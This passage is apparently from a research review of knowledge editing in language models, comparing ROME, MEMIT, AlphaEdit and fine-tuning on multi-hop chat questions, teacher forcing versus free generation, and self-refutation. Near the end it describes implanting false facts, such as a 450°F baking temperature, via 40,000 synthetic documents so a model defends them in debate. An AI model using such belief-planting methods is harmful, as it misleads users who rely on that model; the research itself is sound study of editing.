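$$\varphi_{r_2}\big(\varphi_{r_1}(s_1)\big) = \varphi_{r_2}(o_1^*) = o_2^*$$

Ye and colleagues use $C$ to denote the model's general procedure for breaking up a question and combining the results. Chat training and reinforcement learning strengthen this procedure, and the model does not have to learn it from the edit.

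Ordinary probability gives another way to see the advantage. If $z$ is the text that a model writes before its answer $a$, then

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_z P(z \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, z)$$

An edit only has to raise the probability of a $z$ that names Sunak. Once the name is in the text, the second factor depends on a fact about Sunak that the model learned in training. Writing the name also removes the depth problem, because the model runs all its layers again with "Sunak" in the input.

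Reasoning in steps only partly solves the identifiability problem. The edit request doesn't include the chat question either, so the model's first step may not use the new fact. But that step is close to a paraphrase of the edited sentence, so success is much more plausible than for a compound sentence.

The edit must also leave $C$ intact, which it may not do after many edits. Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its average score on five sets of mathematics problems was 53.5 percent before editing, 50.7 percent after 10 ROME edits and zero after 100. With AlphaEdit, the score was still 53.1 percent after 100 edits.

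### The chat experiment

Ye and colleagues used fine-tuning, MEND, ROME or MEMIT to insert false facts from EVOKE, one at a time. They entered EVOKE's multi-hop questions as user messages, with the default settings and no instruction to reason in steps. One edit changed the country of Wanne-Eickel Central Station from Germany to Switzerland, and the question was about the official languages of the station's country.

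Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored each reply from 0 to 5 for "factuality", meaning whether its reasoning used the new fact. A reply scored 5 if it clearly used the new fact to reach its conclusion, 3 if it mixed new and old facts, 1 if it was unrelated to either, and 0 if it relied on the old fact, rejected the new one or was empty. The table shows the average scores, rescaled to be out of 100.

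| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

The unedited models' low scores show that the edits caused the improvement. The judge also seems reliable. On a sample of 100 replies, its scores averaged 3.21 out of 5 and those of human raters averaged 3.17, with a correlation of 0.88. The edited models mostly wrote natural prose, but fine-tuning reduced Mistral's fluency score to 21.4 out of 100.

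ROME's score of 65.8 on Qwen3.5 is an average that includes partial credit, not the percentage of correct answers. Of the replies, 56.7 percent received full marks, 24.2 percent received zero, and the other 19.1 percent must have averaged about 2.4 out of 5. Ye and colleagues interpret this split as a sign that the model usually either uses the new fact throughout the chain or doesn't use it at all.

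A language model also classified Qwen3.5's correct replies. After the ROME edit, 81.3 percent worked through the first hop and then the second, compared with 75 percent before it. The rest gave the final answer immediately, and some then explained it. This doesn't prove that the written steps were necessary. Testing that would require asking the same edited model the same questions without allowing any intermediate text.

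The new score also can't be compared directly with older tests. On the older measure, Qwen3.5 edited with ROME gave the inserted object a higher probability than the correct answer 30.2 percent of the time on the same EVOKE questions. The new score grades a whole reply instead of comparing two probabilities, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure how much the chat setting helped.

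Ye and colleagues conclude that generalization improves with a model's general ability, and they rank their four models in the order shown in the table. Scores for ROME and MEMIT rise in that order, but scores for fine-tuning and MEND do not. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, scored 49.6 with ROME, about three quarters of Qwen3.5's score. Strong reasoning ability may therefore explain less of the result than a tendency to answer in sentences.

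One published example shows why the judge has to read the reasoning as well as the answer. The edit changes an official language from English to German, and the question asks which language family that language belongs to. English and German are both Germanic, so a model that ignored the edit would still give the correct answer.

### Why some replies fail

The results don't show which step fails when a reply scores zero. ROME passed the recall test on every edit to Qwen3.5, but the test only required the new object to be a more probable completion of a sentence than the old one. Ye and colleagues do not report how often the model gave the new fact when asked only for that fact in a chat. Some replies may have begun with the old fact, and others may have stated the new one and then dropped it. In Ye and colleagues' published example of a zero score, a model edited with MEMIT gives the new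 first-hop answer, retracts it and answers from the original fact.

The questions are also a favourable case because they name the edited subject. Written steps should be especially useful when the edited subject is an unnamed bridge entity, as in the *WALL-E* question. Once the model writes "University of Glasgow", it computes the missing subject key. *EngramEdit* (2026), which stores new facts in a memory attached to the model, explains its results on MQuAKE chains of up to four hops similarly. A written intermediate step can activate the updated memory entry for the next fact.

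Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, also had a language model judge the open-ended answers of edited chat models, but models edited with standard methods still generally did poorly on MQuAKE's multi-hop questions. Zhong and colleagues had earlier found that step-by-step prompting helped GPT-J only modestly after a ROME edit.

### Teacher forcing and free generation

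The chat experiment also differs from many older ones in how it obtains the model's answer. Many editing studies use teacher forcing, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes as appending the correct answer to the question and running the model once over the whole text. At each position, the scorer checks which token the model would have chosen next. If $x$ is the question, $y^*$ the correct answer and $\hat{y}$ the model's own output, the two procedures are

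$$\text{teacher forcing:}\quad \hat{y}_j = \arg\max_y P(y \mid x,\, y^*_{<j})$$

$$\text{free generation:}\quad \hat{y}_j = \arg\max_y P(y \mid x,\, \hat{y}_{<j})$$

Suppose the correct answer is "Akshata Murty" and the edited model would say "Rishi Sunak". If each word is one token, then under teacher forcing the model gets the first word wrong, but it is then given "Akshata" and probably predicts "Murty". It then scores 50% for an answer it would not have given. In free generation, a wrong first word affects everything after it. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore treats free generation as a core measure.

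Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices matter in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They edited Llama 3 8B with answers to 3,000 ordinary questions, one at a time, and asked each question again, preceded by a task instruction. In the table, each column after the first changes one part of the procedure. The first two columns show the share of tokens that match the correct answer, and the last two show the share of answers that a language model judged correct.

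| Method | Teacher forcing | Free generation, cut to the correct length | Same, marked by a judge | Judge, with the model deciding when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 93.7% | 80.0% | 75.1% | 52.8% |
| ROME | 93.0% | 85.1% | 78.3% | 55.6% |
| MEMIT | 90.7% | 78.6% | 70.4% | 52.9% |
| WISE | 83.8% | 59.2% | 48.2% | 10.8% |

Replacing teacher forcing with free generation lowered the scores by 8 to 25 points. Letting the model decide when to stop lowered them by another 18 to 37 points, because edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. For example, one model was asked when April Fools' Day ends and answered "April 1st", then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Across six methods on Llama 2 7B, average accuracy was 38.5 percent under realistic conditions, while earlier studies had reported about 96 percent.

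These tests covered only the edited fact. For compound questions, teacher forcing can raise the score by correcting the model's mistakes as it goes, but it also prevents the model from writing an intermediate step, which can lower the score.

Teacher forcing can't explain every poor result in the older literature. RippleEdits let the model generate its own answer and still found many failures, but it checked only the next 20 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

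### When reasoning undoes the edit

Longer replies give a model more chances to use a new fact, but also to contradict it. Ren and colleagues compared edits to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with edits to an ordinary chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They made 100 edits separately, let the models generate freely, and had another language model judge the answers. The dependent questions covered other names for the subject, reversed relations and short chains.

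| Method | Chat model: edited fact | Chat model: dependent questions | Reasoning model: edited fact | Reasoning model: dependent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 80% | 9% | 36% | 18% |
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 10% | 43% | 9% |
| MEND | 18% | 12% | 36% | 15% |

After a ROME edit, the reasoning model gave the edited fact less than half as often as the chat model but did twice as well on questions that depended on it. This fits the idea that reasoning in steps helps a model use whatever part of an edit survives. However, the reasoning model showed no such benefit after an AlphaEdit edit, and the comparison is confounded because the reasoning model could write 1,024 tokens and the chat model only 50.

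Giving the model the new fact as text helped much more. With the same reasoning model, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), a simple retrieval method that doesn't change the weights, scored 85 percent on edited facts and 42 percent on questions that depend on them.

The reasoning model's written traces show how an edit can work at first and then fail. After an edit that made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, the model began with "Dagobert?", continued with "Wait, no", and eventually settled on Clovis I. That answer matched neither the edit nor the original fact, since Eteocles is the son of Oedipus in Greek myth. A test that checked only the first word would have counted the edit as a success.

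Another edit placed the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax". The model's reasoning treated Hornax as the name of the star, and it answered "Hercules", the real constellation. In a third case, the edit made Darius III the spouse of Atreus. The model first gave that answer. Its reasoning then identified Atreus as a Greek name and described the marriage as implausible, and its final answer did not name a spouse.

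*CRANE* (2026) reports that when a new fact contradicts an image given to an edited model, the model can reject the fact in its reasoning trace even if the edit stored it correctly.

Li and colleagues used single-hop questions to measure how often edited chat models state a new fact and then deny it, which they call the self-refutation rate. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B about the edited fact directly, the rate was between 4.1 and 29.3 percent, depending on the editor. They then asked a harder question that offered both the old and new answers and prompted the model to say more about the subject. When they counted a failure on either question, the rate was nearly 30 percent for AlphaEdit and as high as 47.3 percent for AdaLoRA, a form of fine-tuning.

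To test whether damage from editing causes models to contradict a new fact, researchers made an unedited Qwen2.5 7B begin its reply with the new fact. It then contradicted that fact 95.6 percent of the time. When the prompt also included an invented story explaining the change, such as a diplomatic agreement to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the rate fell to 6.6 percent.

Li and colleagues conclude that inserting isolated facts is inherently flawed. The test doesn't fully support that, because an unedited model can be expected to correct a false sentence at the start of its reply. Edited models contradicted the new fact much less often than the unedited model did, so the edits did more than insert words into the reply. But the story's large effect does suggest that a model is more likely to keep a new fact if it fits with the model's other knowledge. *One Mask to Rule Them All* found that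 the original facts remain encoded after editing, so they may well reappear in a long reply.

CODE, a method from the same paper, is based on this observation. The original model answers questions with the story in its prompt, and the edited copy learns to give similar answers without the story. Self-refutation fell to as low as 1.8 percent, and multi-hop accuracy reached 83.5 percent in the best setting.

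### Usable facts and revised beliefs

When a model writes out the first hop, it turns a compound question into two simple ones. A correct reply shows that the model can use the new fact in its reasoning, but not that the edit has changed what it would say about the Prime Minister's wife without that step. It might still complete a sentence about her with "Carrie Johnson". The process resembles that of the memory-based systems, except that the new name comes from the model's weights instead of a stored sentence.

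For a chatbot that has time to reason, it may be enough to work out the consequences of an edit when someone asks. This is less reliable when the model has to answer in one word, or when the task gives no hint that the edited fact is relevant.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this second situation with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. After AlphaEdit edits, the model could write full replies but generally failed to apply the false facts in such tasks.

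The contrast with the EVOKE results makes sense, because a question about the country of Wanne-Eickel station indicates which fact to look up, while a question about bakery safety does not. The edits were also more demanding, since Slocum and colleagues had to split descriptions several paragraphs long into many single-sentence edits for AlphaEdit.

Fine-tuning on synthetic documents worked much better. For each false fact, the researchers trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model then usually applied the fact in indirect tasks and defended it in debate, though facts that contradicted basic science were more fragile. In Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens barely weakened the implanted facts. Reasoning therefore doesn't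 always lead a model back to the original fact, but this training took far more text than the single sentence that ROME needs.

Ye and colleagues tested only chains with one edit each, so it is unknown whether written steps help as much with lists, intersections or deletions. For the question about *Christine* and *Pacific Heights*, a chat model could write out both lists of filming locations and compare them, which should make the intersection easier to find. But if the edit had made the model drop Los Angeles from its list for *Christine*, it would compare the wrong lists. A model that still listed John as a Microsoft manager could write his name in the first step and carry the error through to the answer.
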